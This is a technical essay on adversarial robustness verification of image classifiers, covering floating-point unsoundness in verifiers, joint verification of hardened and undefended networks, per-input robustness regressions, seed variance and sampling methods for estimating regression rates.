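Even a correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Verifiers usually analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but computers round, and the result can depend on the precision and the order of additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer that works from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0.

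In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built hidden switches into an MNIST network using sums whose results depend on numerical precision or the order of additions. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They then tested ten combinations of verifier and hardware settings on 100 images. All ten missed a switch that depended on precision and the hardest switch that depended on the order of additions. Making the verifier more precise doesn't solve the problem, because it would still analyse a different calculation from the one the deployed network performs.

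Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive verifiers, so the results don't show how often rounding matters in an ordinary network. In a network without such a switch, rounding should matter mainly for images whose scores are almost tied. But the usual verifier output isn't enough to prove a regression in a deployed system. The attack on the hardened network should run on the deployed version, which is easy to arrange. The lower bound for the undefended network has to account for that network's actual arithmetic, which is much harder. Szász and colleagues suggest that this will require strong assumptions, such as a fixed precision and a known order of operations.

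### Verifying both networks at once

When the two distances are nearly equal, a question about both networks together can settle a case that separate intervals leave open. Suppose a verifier proves that no change of size u₀ or less fools the hardened network without also fooling the undefended one. There are two possibilities:

- The hardened network has an adversarial example within u₀. The nearest one also fools the undefended network, so d₀ ≤ d₁.
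- The hardened network has no adversarial example within u₀. Then d₁ > u₀ ≥ d₀.

The input has not regressed in either case, and we can prove this without knowing either distance exactly. If the two networks are identical, for instance, the separate intervals for their distances would normally keep overlapping however narrow they became, but the joint statement is obviously true.

If the verifier finds a change that fools only the hardened network, this doesn't prove a regression, because a different, smaller change may fool the undefended network. Proving a regression means finding some r for which a change of size at most r fools the hardened network but no such change fools the undefended one. Each network can be checked separately for this, so joint verification helps only to rule regressions out.

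A joint method can be more precise because it keeps track of what the networks have in common. Suppose one network computes 2x and the other 2.1x, for x between 0 and 1. Their separate ranges are 0 to 2 and 0 to 2.1, which only shows that the difference lies between −2 and 2.1. Calculating the difference directly gives 0.1x, which is between 0 and 0.1.

Tools for such questions are new. VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language for verification questions, added support for questions about several networks in version 2.0, in 2026. In the older format, a user could still merge two networks into one with a shared input. Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT, which came third, handled multi-network questions with approximations that track relations between inputs and networks. None of the benchmarks described for the competition pairs a hardened network with its undefended version. Joint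 verification would probably help most where the hardened network started as a copy of the undefended one, since networks trained from different random weights may share little internal structure.

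## What a score for one network leaves out

Most robustness evaluations measure one network, but finding the inputs that became easier to attack requires comparing the hardened network with an unhardened one, input by input. Researchers can't identify these inputs if they measure only the hardened network or summarise each network separately. It is also a mistake to report one trained network's result as a property of the training method, because a second run of the same training would give a different network.

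### Twelve networks at 200 budgets

A robustness distribution is more informative than robust accuracy at one budget. Bosman and colleagues computed such distributions for 12 ordinarily trained, fully connected MNIST networks that verification researchers often use. For each network, they used the images it classified correctly among the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. For each image, they searched a grid of 200 budgets between 0.001 and 0.399 for the largest that a verifier could prove safe. This took 8,132 processor-hours for about 2,300 combinations of image and network.

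For two of these networks, which one looks more robust depends on the budget. The table shows the share of correctly classified training images that each network provably gets right at each of two budgets.

| Budget | Network with 669,000 parameters | Network with 2.9 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

The smaller network would score higher at a budget of 0.012, which is common in verification work, and the larger would score higher at 0.04. If misclassified images count as failures, the smaller network scores about 99 images out of 100 at 0.012 and the larger about 87. At 0.04, the smaller scores about 49 and the larger about 61. Replacing either network with the other would therefore leave at least a dozen or so images with a smaller proven distance.

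Here the two distributions do reveal losses, because their curves cross.

### Do networks find the same images hard?

If every network ranked the images in the same order, from easiest to hardest to attack, we could infer a lot about individual images from a shift in the distribution. Bosman and colleagues tested whether the networks agree on the order using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two networks rank the images identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They calculated it for every pair of the 12 networks, using the images that both classified correctly.

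| | Average | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Test images | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

In both rows, the lowest correlation is between the two networks that swapped places in the previous table. Networks with similar architectures tended to have higher correlations.

For each network, the distributions of distances on training and test images were statistically indistinguishable. But the correlation between networks was clearly lower on the test images. For one pair, it was 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images.

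Each pair's correlation is based on about 100 images, so it could easily be off by 0.1 or more. The 12 networks also differ in architecture, so the figures don't isolate the effect of retraining. All 12 are undefended, and Bosman and colleagues don't report a correlation between an undefended network and its hardened version.

That missing correlation largely determines how many images regress. Suppose the logarithms of the distances follow a normal distribution on both networks, with the same standard deviation σ, and that hardening multiplies the median distance by k. If the correlation between the two sets of logarithms is ρ, the share of images whose distance falls is

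Φ( −ln k / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a number. With σ = 0.5, which is about the spread on one of the 12 networks, the shares are:

| Median distance multiplied by | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |

Within each row, the undefended and hardened distributions stay the same, and only the pairing of images between them changes. Even so, when the median doubles, the share of regressions ranges from 1.4% to 16%.

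Real changes are probably less even than this. In the 2017 experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the mean distance rose by a factor of 4.2, but the distance fell for a fifth of the measured pairs of image and target. Hardening seems to have helped some pairs a lot and others not at all, and a single multiplier can't represent that difference.

### A better distribution with a worse input

As mentioned earlier, Bosman and colleagues write that adversarial training increased robustness for "the entire set of verified inputs". They base this on cumulative curves and box plots for the fully connected networks, which show the distances moving upwards as a group. If the sentence means that the whole distribution moved, the plots support it for the MNIST networks. If it means that every input gained, they can't, as four invented inputs show:

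| Input | d(x), undefended | d(x), hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

After hardening, the smallest distance has risen from 0.02 to 0.05, the second smallest from 0.04 to 0.10, the third from 0.06 to 0.12 and the largest from 0.08 to 0.14. The mean has roughly doubled. Every curve, box plot and average would show an improvement, but input 3 is easier to attack than before.

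The same four hardened values could belong to the inputs in 24 different orders, of which 12 produce a regression and 12 produce none.

The published numbers are consistent with such a loss. On the PGD-trained version of the network with 2.9 million parameters, the lowest proven distance among correctly classified test images was 0.007. On the undefended version, the lowest was 0.005 and the mean was 0.073. The image at 0.007 therefore lost proven distance unless the undefended network misclassified it or its proven distance there was already 0.005 or 0.007. Even a loss of proven distance might not be a true regression, because the verifier may have proven less than the real distance on the hardened network.

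Individual inputs are more likely to lose robustness when the average hardly changes. For a small convolutional MNIST network, which the statement about "the entire set" doesn't cover, DiffAI training raised the mean proven distance only from 0.138 to 0.149. Under the model above, a shift that small would mean that around 40% of the distances fell. But the average gap between the verifier's bounds was 0.012 before hardening and 0.006 after, about as large as the rise, so for many inputs the bounds wouldn't show whether the distance rose or fell.

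A scatter plot with one point per image would show which images lost proven distance after hardening. The horizontal axis would give the image's proven distance for the undefended network, and the vertical axis its distance for the hardened version, so every image that lost distance would fall below the diagonal. Bosman and colleagues drew plots like this, but only for pairs of undefended networks.

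### How much the score varies between training runs

Even a careful paired comparison covers only the two networks in it. That is enough for choosing between them, but a claim about adversarial training in general must also account for how the results might differ with another random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. They stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, stopping training at 84% test accuracy. The table gives the share of images that the verifier proved robust and how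 much that share varied across the ten networks.

| Dataset | Budget | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The accuracies of the MNIST networks had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points. Le and Cao compare the variation in proven robustness with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest gain in each paper was between 2.04 and 9.85 points.

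The variation is less alarming when expressed as a distance. Between budgets of 0.006 and 0.008, the mean score drops by 59 points, or about 30 points for every 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a shift of about 0.001 in the proven distances, a seventh of the budget. Many images have proven distances close to the budget, so a modest shift moves a large share of them across it.

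Much of this may also reflect differences in how easily the verifier handles each network, since an image counts as a failure if the verifier runs out of time. Bosman and colleagues proved at least 93% of images safe at 0.012 on the two undefended MNIST networks compared above, so it would be surprising if nearly half of the images had true distances below 0.007 on Le and Cao's networks, though the architectures differ.

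The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the 11 papers. It uses the budget with the largest variation, whereas the standard deviation on the Mars photographs was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at the other five budgets. And Le and Cao trained only undefended networks, while the papers concern networks trained to be provably robust, which may vary less. But even a standard deviation of 6 points is a problem for anyone who compares single networks, because the difference between two networks from the same recipe would then have a standard deviation of 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points.

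The robust accuracy of hardened networks seems much more stable. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), five runs of one method on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes scored between 22.12% and 22.52% under PGD, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports spreads of 0.12 to 0.68 points in AutoAttack accuracy over three seeds on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. At 10/255, the spread reached 0.89 points for one of the methods that hadn't collapsed.

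Part of the reason may be that distances on hardened networks are more spread out. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the comparison by Xu and colleagues lost about 4 points of robust accuracy per grey level between 2/255 and 8/255. At that rate, a half-point difference between runs corresponds to a shift of only about a tenth of a grey level. A single run is therefore a reasonable guide to a method's *average* under attack if the claimed gain is more than about a point and training doesn't collapse on some seeds.

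### The same average on different images

The average score can stay stable across runs even if the images that resist attack change. Two networks that each score 22% could succeed on exactly the same images or on entirely different ones. Yan and colleagues found that ordinary errors shift between images from run to run.

Le and Cao split the 100 test images into two halves and checked whether networks that did well on proven robustness in one half also did well in the other. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966 at every budget, so some seeds did produce networks that were easier to prove robust across the test images. For the Mars photographs, it was as low as 0.311. We would expect a low correlation if the networks differed mostly in which images they handled well and much less in how many, although ten networks are too few to measure the correlation precisely.

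*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) found that networks with the same architecture, training and overall robustness, but different initial weights, had different weak points. The adversarial examples for one image lay in different directions from it, depending on the network. However, this doesn't show that their distances differ, because two networks' nearest adversarial examples can lie in different directions at the same distance from the image.

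The best evidence against large per-image differences between seeds comes from *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, whose experiments included five undefended and five adversarially trained MNIST networks. For one image, the L2 distances found by an attack varied less between seeds than between images on one network, so the paper used a single seed for each CIFAR-10 model. A single seed is sensible for describing average distances, but the published comparison shows only one image and doesn't settle whether retraining can produce regressions. If distances range from 0.01 to 0.15 across images, a 13% difference between seeds is comparatively small, but it is as large as the average fall in the 2017 experiment.

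*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) compared networks of several architectures, hardened at L2 budgets of up to 3. On ImageNet, as the training budget rose, the networks' internal representations became more similar, but two networks gave the same answer on a smaller share of unaltered images. The paper was testing a 2022 argument by Jones and colleagues that hardening makes networks more alike, which they summarized as "if you've trained one, you've trained them all". Hardening might be expected to have this effect because it rules out many of the patterns that an undefended network could rely on.

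Some of that drop is expected, because hardened networks make more errors and so can disagree more often. However, Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement was well below the maximum that the networks' accuracies allowed. The disagreement came mainly from the last layer. Replacing that layer with a newly trained one made the networks agree more often, but they lost some accuracy and robustness. The study didn't measure adversarial distances, but when two hardened networks disagree on an image, at least one misclassifies it, so the image's distance for that network is zero without any attack.

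### Architecture as another source of variation

A training method can also look better or worse depending on the architecture. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained 6,466 small architectures with the same adversarial recipe, using three seeds on each of three datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a one-step attack ranged from about 40% to 70%, far wider than the variation between seeds reported above, though this range includes architectures that nobody would choose in practice.

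Wu and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier benchmark of the same architectures after ordinary training. Rankings by accuracy on unaltered images correlated at 0.977 between the two benchmarks, but rankings by accuracy under PGD at 8/255 correlated at only 0.382. An architecture's robustness before hardening therefore predicted its robustness afterwards poorly, at least at this budget. Networks with ordinary training usually score close to zero at 8/255, so the order among them may be mostly noise. Minimal adversarial distances would give a more meaningful ranking, because they still differ between networks that all score zero.

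### Separating hardening from retraining

To find out whether hardening brings the boundary closer to an image, researchers need several networks of each kind. Suppose they train five undefended and five hardened networks with the same architecture, data and training schedule, each from its own seed. Only the hardened five see altered images. The researchers then measure every image's minimal adversarial distance on all ten networks. Three invented images show what they might find:

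| Image | Five undefended networks | Five hardened networks | Pairings with a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.041, 0.036, 0.044, 0.039, 0.040 | 0.035, 0.047, 0.038, 0.043, 0.037 | 14 of 25 |
| Q | 0.052, 0.050, 0.054, 0.049, 0.055 | 0.041, 0.044, 0.039, 0.045, 0.042 | 25 of 25 |
| R | 0.031, 0.030, 0.033, 0.029, 0.034 | 0.028, 0.110, 0.125, 0.118, 0.121 | 5 of 25 |

All three images regress when only the first network of each kind is compared, but the results from all ten show that the regressions have different explanations. Image P has the same average distance to the boundary, 0.040, on both kinds of network, so its smaller distance in the first comparison is ordinary variation from retraining. Image Q is closer to the boundary on every hardened network than on any undefended one, which suggests that hardening caused the change. Image R is usually much farther from the boundary after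 hardening, but one hardened network has a weak spot there. The regression is real for anyone who deploys that network, though training again with another seed might remove it.

The 25 pairings all come from the same ten networks, so they aren't independent trials. A fair test is based on how often a pattern like Q's would arise by chance. If hardening made no difference to an image, any five of the ten distances would be equally likely to belong to the hardened networks. There are 252 ways to choose five from ten, so the chance that the hardened networks would have the five smallest distances is 1 in 252. With three networks of each kind, the chance is 1 in 20. With one of each, as in 2017, it is 1 in 2, so a single pair of networks can't provide evidence about the cause.

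Among 1,000 images that hardening doesn't affect, about four would match Q's pattern by chance. Finding 40 matches would be good evidence that hardening causes some regressions, but it wouldn't show which of the 40 occurred by chance. Testing ten networks of each kind would reduce the expected number of chance matches to well below one.

If the hardened networks start as copies of undefended ones, each undefended network should also continue with ordinary training for as many steps as its copy spends on adversarial training. Otherwise, the extra steps alone could explain the difference between them.

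*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) trains four more copies of each attacked network, using the same procedure but different seeds, to distinguish adversarial examples that exploit real patterns in the data from those that exploit flaws in one network. It does this for both ordinary and adversarial training, so these networks could also be used to compare distances before and after hardening. Bosman and colleagues call for a more systematic study of different training methods on one architecture.

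Training the extra networks needn't take much compute. Wu and colleagues trained about 58,000 in 107,000 GPU-hours, an average of less than two hours each, though they used small images and only 50 epochs. Verification takes more compute. The full search on the undefended MNIST network with 2.9 million parameters took about five processor-hours per image.

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) reports that different attacks rank images by the size of the change needed to fool a network in almost the same order, so attacks can first narrow the candidates to images that look consistently worse after hardening. Proving that such an image regressed in all 25 pairings then takes only one verifier query for each of the five undefended networks. Each query checks whether the image is safe at the largest of the five distances at which the attacks fooled the hardened networks.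 With a limit of one hour per query, this takes at most five hours per image.

### When one average is enough

Most researchers won't train ten networks to evaluate one defence, and for many purposes they don't need to. Adversarial training on a large dataset takes far more computation than it did in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and computing exact distances is infeasible for most large classifiers. When two methods differ by ten points in average robust accuracy, comparing one network from each is usually enough to identify the better method.

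A single number also lets people compare defences that different groups built years apart. RobustBench can rank 98 CIFAR-10 models because it tests them all with the same attacks at the same budget. Requiring an undefended counterpart for each would exclude models for which nobody has trained one. But the leaderboard could keep its ranking and still support paired comparisons if it published each model's result on each test image. For 98 models and 10,000 images, that is 980,000 yes-or-no results, or about 120 kilobytes. Anyone could then count the robustness negative flips between any two of the 4,753 pairs of models without running another attack.

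The average also measures the right thing if the attacker doesn't choose the input. In the example where hardening changed the distances of four inputs from 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 to 0.10, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.14, an attacker with a budget of 0.055 who has to attack whichever input arrives succeeds on two of the four before hardening and on one afterwards. Input 3 becomes vulnerable, but this is outweighed by the gains on inputs 1 and 2, which are now out of the attacker's reach.

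An attacker who can pick any of the four inputs will pick the one closest to the boundary. Hardening raised the smallest distance from 0.02 to 0.05, so this attacker now needs a larger change, and the hardened network's distribution is enough to show how large. The regression matters when the attacker needs input 3 in particular, perhaps because it is one person's face or the sign at one junction. With a budget of 0.055, that attacker fails against the undefended network but succeeds against the hardened one.

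## Choosing the test inputs

A test can show that hardening made one person's face or one road sign easier to attack only if it includes that image. After finding their seven regressions, Carlini and colleagues said that how to pick a "good" set of points was an open question. Two years later, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) wrote in *Robustness of Neural Networks* that researchers typically chose inputs ad hoc because they lacked principled guidance.

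No set of inputs can represent a network for every purpose. The right set depends on what someone wants to claim about the hardened network:

| Claim | Inputs needed | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| It is more robust on average | a random sample of the population | the average on each network |
| At most a given share of inputs became easier to attack | a random sample, larger if the share is small | both networks, input by input |
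| No critical input became easier to attack | every critical input | both networks, input by input |

Suppose a face-recognition system stores 10,000 images, and 20 of them belong to administrators. A random sample of 300 has a 54% chance of including none of the 20. Testing all 20 takes less work and settles the third claim, but the results provide almost no evidence about the other 9,980 images, because the administrators' images are not a random sample.

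The evaluator also needs to define the population. A random sample of MNIST test images supports a claim about the MNIST test set. Whether the claim also holds for the digits on a bank's cheques depends on how similar those digits are to the ones in MNIST, and a larger MNIST sample doesn't help determine that.

### How many inputs are enough?

If k of n independent inputs regressed, the observed rate is p = k/n, and the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate, with z = 1.96:

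[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For the 7 falls in 35 pairs from 2017, this gives an interval of about 10% to 36%. But the 35 pairs came from at most ten images, so they aren't independent. If each image supplies m of the n pairs and the outcomes within an image have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is only n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With 3.5 pairs per image and ρ = 0.5, that is about 16, and the interval widens to about 7% to 45%. The wider interval still assumes that the images were a random sample and that the missing pairs didn't matter.

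Finding no regressions doesn't prove that there are none. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% once n reaches 299.

| Inputs tested, none regressed | Upper limit on the rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 35 | 8.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If one regression turns up, it takes 473 inputs to support the same 1% limit.

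A useful estimate of robust accuracy takes a smaller sample than a useful estimate of the regression rate. With 1,000 random inputs and a robust accuracy near 60%, the 95% interval is about 3 points either way, enough to separate two defences that are ten points apart. If 10 of the same 1,000 inputs regressed, the 95% interval for the regression rate would be 0.5% to 1.8%, which is narrower in points, but its upper end is more than three times its lower end.

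Sometimes a sample is better evidence of losses than of an average improvement. When Angioni and colleagues compared the published models M3 and M5 on 2,000 images, M5 gained 144 images and lost 126. If the images were a random sample, the interval for the net gain of 0.9 points is −0.7 to 2.5, so M5 may be no more robust than M3 in the population. The interval for the share of images lost, 6.3%, is 5.3% to 7.5%.

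### How researchers choose inputs in practice

For MNIST, Bosman and colleagues followed an earlier verification study and used the first 100 images of the training set and the first 100 of the test set. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, they drew 100 images at random from each training and test set. They stratified the traffic-sign samples by class, but with more than 40 classes, each sample has only two or three images per class.

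The first 100 images in a file are as good as a random sample only if their order is unrelated to how hard they are to classify. As a rough check, the published accuracies of the 12 undefended MNIST networks average 96% on the first 100 test images and 95.3% on the whole test set. These images therefore don't look unusually easy or hard to classify, though their distances to the decision boundary could still be unusual.

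Verification competitions aim instead to compare verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that the time limits in each set of questions must normally total no more than six hours, enough for 100 questions of 3.6 minutes or six of an hour. The traffic-sign set has three images for each of three networks, with five perturbation budgets per image and 480 seconds per question, which fills the six hours exactly. The set for the network with 138 million parameters has 18 questions.

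Several of the image sets also leave out cases that are too easy. For two vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the organisers removed every image on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, and every image that a fast incomplete verifier could prove robust. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network. For CIFAR-100, they removed the easily proved images but kept some with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the set, to catch verifiers that wrongly report robustness.

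A score on a filtered test set can't be read as robust accuracy. Suppose an attack fools a network on 250 of 1,000 images, a fast verifier proves it robust on another 600, and both groups are removed. If a slower verifier proves it robust on 90 of the remaining 150, the score on the filtered set is 60%, but the network is provably robust on 69% of all the images. Readers can calculate the second figure if the number of images removed at each step is published. Filtering is a bigger problem for studying regressions, because it removes the images on which the hardened network is easiest to attack.

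### Bias from filters and timeouts

Many evaluations keep only correctly classified images. How this affects the regression rate depends on which network has to be correct. Take 1,000 invented images:

| Undefended | Hardened | Images | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 900 | 60 |
| right | wrong | 50 | 50 |
| wrong | right | 20 | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | 30 | 0 |

The true rate is 110 in 1,000, or 11%. Keeping only the images that both networks get right gives 60 in 900, or 6.7%, and requiring only the hardened network to be right gives 6.5%. Requiring only the undefended network to be right gives 110 in 950, or 11.6%. This last filter loses no regressions, because the images it removes start at distance zero and can't get any closer. Multiplying 11.6% by the share of images kept, 95%, gives the true rate.

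Timeouts are harder to correct for because the missing result is unknown. In the 2017 experiment, the attack had produced a distance for all 90 pairs before the verifier started, so we can compare the finished and unfinished pairs. On the undefended network, Carlini and colleagues report a mean L∞ attack distance of 0.042 for the 38 pairs that finished and 0.063 for all 90. The 52 unfinished pairs must have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice as far from the boundary as the finished ones. On the hardened network, the nine unfinished pairs averaged about 0.29, compared with 0.211 for the rest.

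This supports the earlier suspicion that most of the completed comparisons were for pairs that started with a small distance, which had little room to fall. The share of falls among them may therefore underestimate how often distances fall across all pairs.

The problem is worse for larger networks. On one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, Bosman and colleagues got no answer to any query for 21.9% of the test images after ordinary training and 47.2% after PGD training. On a residual network, the share rose from 18.9% after ordinary training to 59.5% after FGSM training. They decided against replacing the unsolved images with ones the verifier could solve, because the sample would then favour images that are easy to verify.

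It is safer to report the undecided inputs and calculate the rate twice, first counting all of them as regressions and then none. If 280 of 300 random inputs show no regression and 20 time out, the observed rate is between 0% and 6.7%. With sampling error as well, the true rate could still be 9%. Dropping the 20 inputs would have put the upper limit at about 1.1%.

### Can 100 images stand for the rest?

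Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the distances on training and test images for any of the 12 undefended MNIST networks. For 11 of the 12, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. They conclude that it should be possible to determine a network's robustness without evaluating many inputs.

Both findings rest on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. For distances, that gap is the largest difference in robust accuracy at any budget, counting only correctly classified images. With 100 images in each set, the gap must be about 19 points to be significant at the 5% level. If test images are 10% closer to the boundary than training images, and the logarithms of the distances have a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest true gap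 is 8 points, which the test usually won't detect. The threshold falls to 8 points only with more than 500 images in each set.

There are hints of such a difference in the paper's table for the 12 networks. The mean distance is lower on test images than on training images for ten networks and equal for the other two. On average it is about 7% lower. In another table, however, the test means for two of the networks are no lower than the training means. The twelve results also aren't independent, because all the networks used the same images, and the 100 test images may have been a little harder. Still, "no significant difference" here is compatible with a difference large enough to matter.

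A log-normal shape would be useful because a few images could then be used to predict the rare, very small distances. But 100 images are too few to establish that shape, as the results for the network with 2.9 million parameters show. Of its correctly classified training images, 7% had proven distances below 0.012 and 34% below 0.04. A log-normal curve that matched both shares would have a mean of about 0.12, but the network's mean distance was 0.073. The distances still passed the test for a log-normal shape, because with 93 images the test allows a gap of about 14 percentage points between the data and the curve. If the curve was fitted to the same images, that threshold is too lenient and should be about 9 points.

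For five of the networks, Bosman and colleagues compared the original 100 training images with 400 others. The two sets didn't differ significantly, but the test rejected the log-normal shape on the 400 images. Bosman and colleagues attribute the rejections to the test being too strict for large samples, especially when the distances can take only the values on a grid. The grid probably contributes. But the test's rejection threshold drops from 14 points with 100 images to 7 with 400, so the test may also have detected a real departure from the log-normal shape that it couldn't detect in the smaller sample.

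The shape was even less regular after hardening. The two fully connected MNIST architectures were each hardened in two ways, and the test rejected the log-normal shape in seven of eight cases, counting training and test images separately. On the fully connected traffic-sign networks, the test rejected the shape for both undefended networks but accepted it in six of eight cases after hardening (all four for the smaller network and two of four for the larger). A curve fitted to an undefended network therefore does not reliably describe the hardened one.

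The regression rate could differ between training and test images even if distances had the same distribution on both, because it also depends on how much the same images are hard for both networks being compared. The average correlation between the undefended networks was 0.55 on training images but 0.39 on test images. If an undefended network and its hardened version had the same correlations, and hardening doubled the median distance, the formula from the previous section would give regressions on about 7% of training images and 10% of test images.

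### Sampling where regressions are likely

When regressions are rare, random sampling wastes most of the verifier's time on inputs that obviously improved. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) gives a procedure for testing AI products in which the tester chooses the grouping variables with a domain expert, finds each group's share of the population, and draws at random within each group. This ensures that small but critical groups appear in the test.

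To study regressions, it is useful to group images by whether attacks find a smaller distance on the hardened network than on the original. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 images are marked as suspicious this way. Unknown to the researchers, 20% of these and 0.5% of the others have regressed, or 2.45% overall. The researchers can verify only 400 images.

| How they draw the 400 | Standard error of the estimated rate |
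|---|---|
| at random | 0.77 points |
| 40 suspicious, 360 others | 0.72 points |
| 200 suspicious, 200 others | 0.53 points |

Taking half the sample from the suspicious group helps much more than matching the population shares, which barely helps. A simple random sample would need about 850 images to do as well. The estimate must then weight the two groups by their population shares, 0.1 and 0.9, because without the weights it would be about 10%, four times the correct value.

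Importance sampling extends this idea from groups to individual inputs. It draws inputs Zᵢ from a distribution Q that favours likely failures, and corrects for this by dividing by how much more likely each input became. With f(Z) = 1 for a regression and 0 otherwise, and P for the population, the estimated rate is

(1/N) · Σ f(Zᵢ) · P(Zᵢ)/Q(Zᵢ).

The estimate can be badly wrong if Q rarely samples a part of the population where regressions occur. If only 1% of the draws above came from the unsuspicious images, each regression found there would carry a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90. One such regression in 400 draws would add 22.5 percentage points to the estimated rate, and most samples would contain none. Defensive mixing limits this error by taking a fixed share λ of the draws from P itself, so that no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the same regression would add 2.3 points. This protection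 matters for hardened networks because gradient masking can keep a regression off the suspicious list.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses defensive mixing to estimate rare errors of language models, and repeatedly adjusts Q towards the failures it has already found. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses defensive mixing for control systems, where the limit on the weights makes a guarantee from a finite sample possible. Mangal and colleagues had earlier proposed a version for neural networks in which a sound approximation first finds the regions that might violate robustness, and sampling then estimates how much of each region actually violates it. All three concern failures of a single system, so applying them to regressions would require bounds on two networks for every draw.

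Some methods choose a varied subset instead of a random one. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compares stratified draws with geometric methods for picking a fraction of the tasks, such as 10%, from a test suite for coding agents. One geometric method, Kennard–Stone, repeatedly adds the task farthest from all those already chosen. This is a sensible way to search for unfamiliar failures, but it gives outliers too much weight. If 99 images are nearly identical and one is very different, a subset of two would include the different one, which would then count for half of the average. Kennard–Stone also doesn't draw at random, so the confidence intervals above don't apply to it.

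### Verifying similar inputs together

Another way to get a larger sample is to verify each input faster. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a complete verifier called BaVerLy:

1. Group images that have the same label and activate similar units in the network.
2. Analyse each image and its allowed changes separately up to a middle layer.
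3. Merge the results for the group, and try to prove the rest of the way for all of them at once.
4. If the proof fails, take out the image that may not be robust, check it alone, and continue with the others.

The merging starts in a middle layer because images that the network represents similarly may be far apart in pixels. Even the closest two MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in L∞, far more than a typical perturbation budget. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times, and up to 4.1 times, faster than verifying images one at a time, which cut one analysis from 24 hours to 6.

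BaVerLy's grouping doesn't bias the sample as testing one representative per group would, because every image still gets its own answer. At 2.3 times the speed, the time needed for 299 inputs would cover about 690, and finding no regressions among them would put an upper bound of about 0.43% on the regression rate. BaVerLy checks all images at the same perturbation budget, which suits counting robustness negative flips. Proving regressions in distance requires a separate radius for each image, so the groups would also have to contain images with similar attack distances.

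### Guarantees beyond the tested inputs

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that proofs for a test set guarantee nothing about unseen inputs. Probabilistic methods can provide some information about these inputs, but evaluators need to check what the probability refers to.

For a population, *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. If s of m independently drawn examples pass a check, then with probability at least 1 − ψ, the share of the population that would pass is at least

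s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / 2m ).

(The paper's full bound also multiplies this by a factor for the uncertainty about each example.) The formula is valid for any s, but it is very loose when nearly everything passes. If all 300 inputs pass and ψ is 5%, it guarantees only 92.2%, while the calculation with (1 − p)ⁿ gives 99%. Hoeffding's inequality would need 18,445 inputs to reach 99%.

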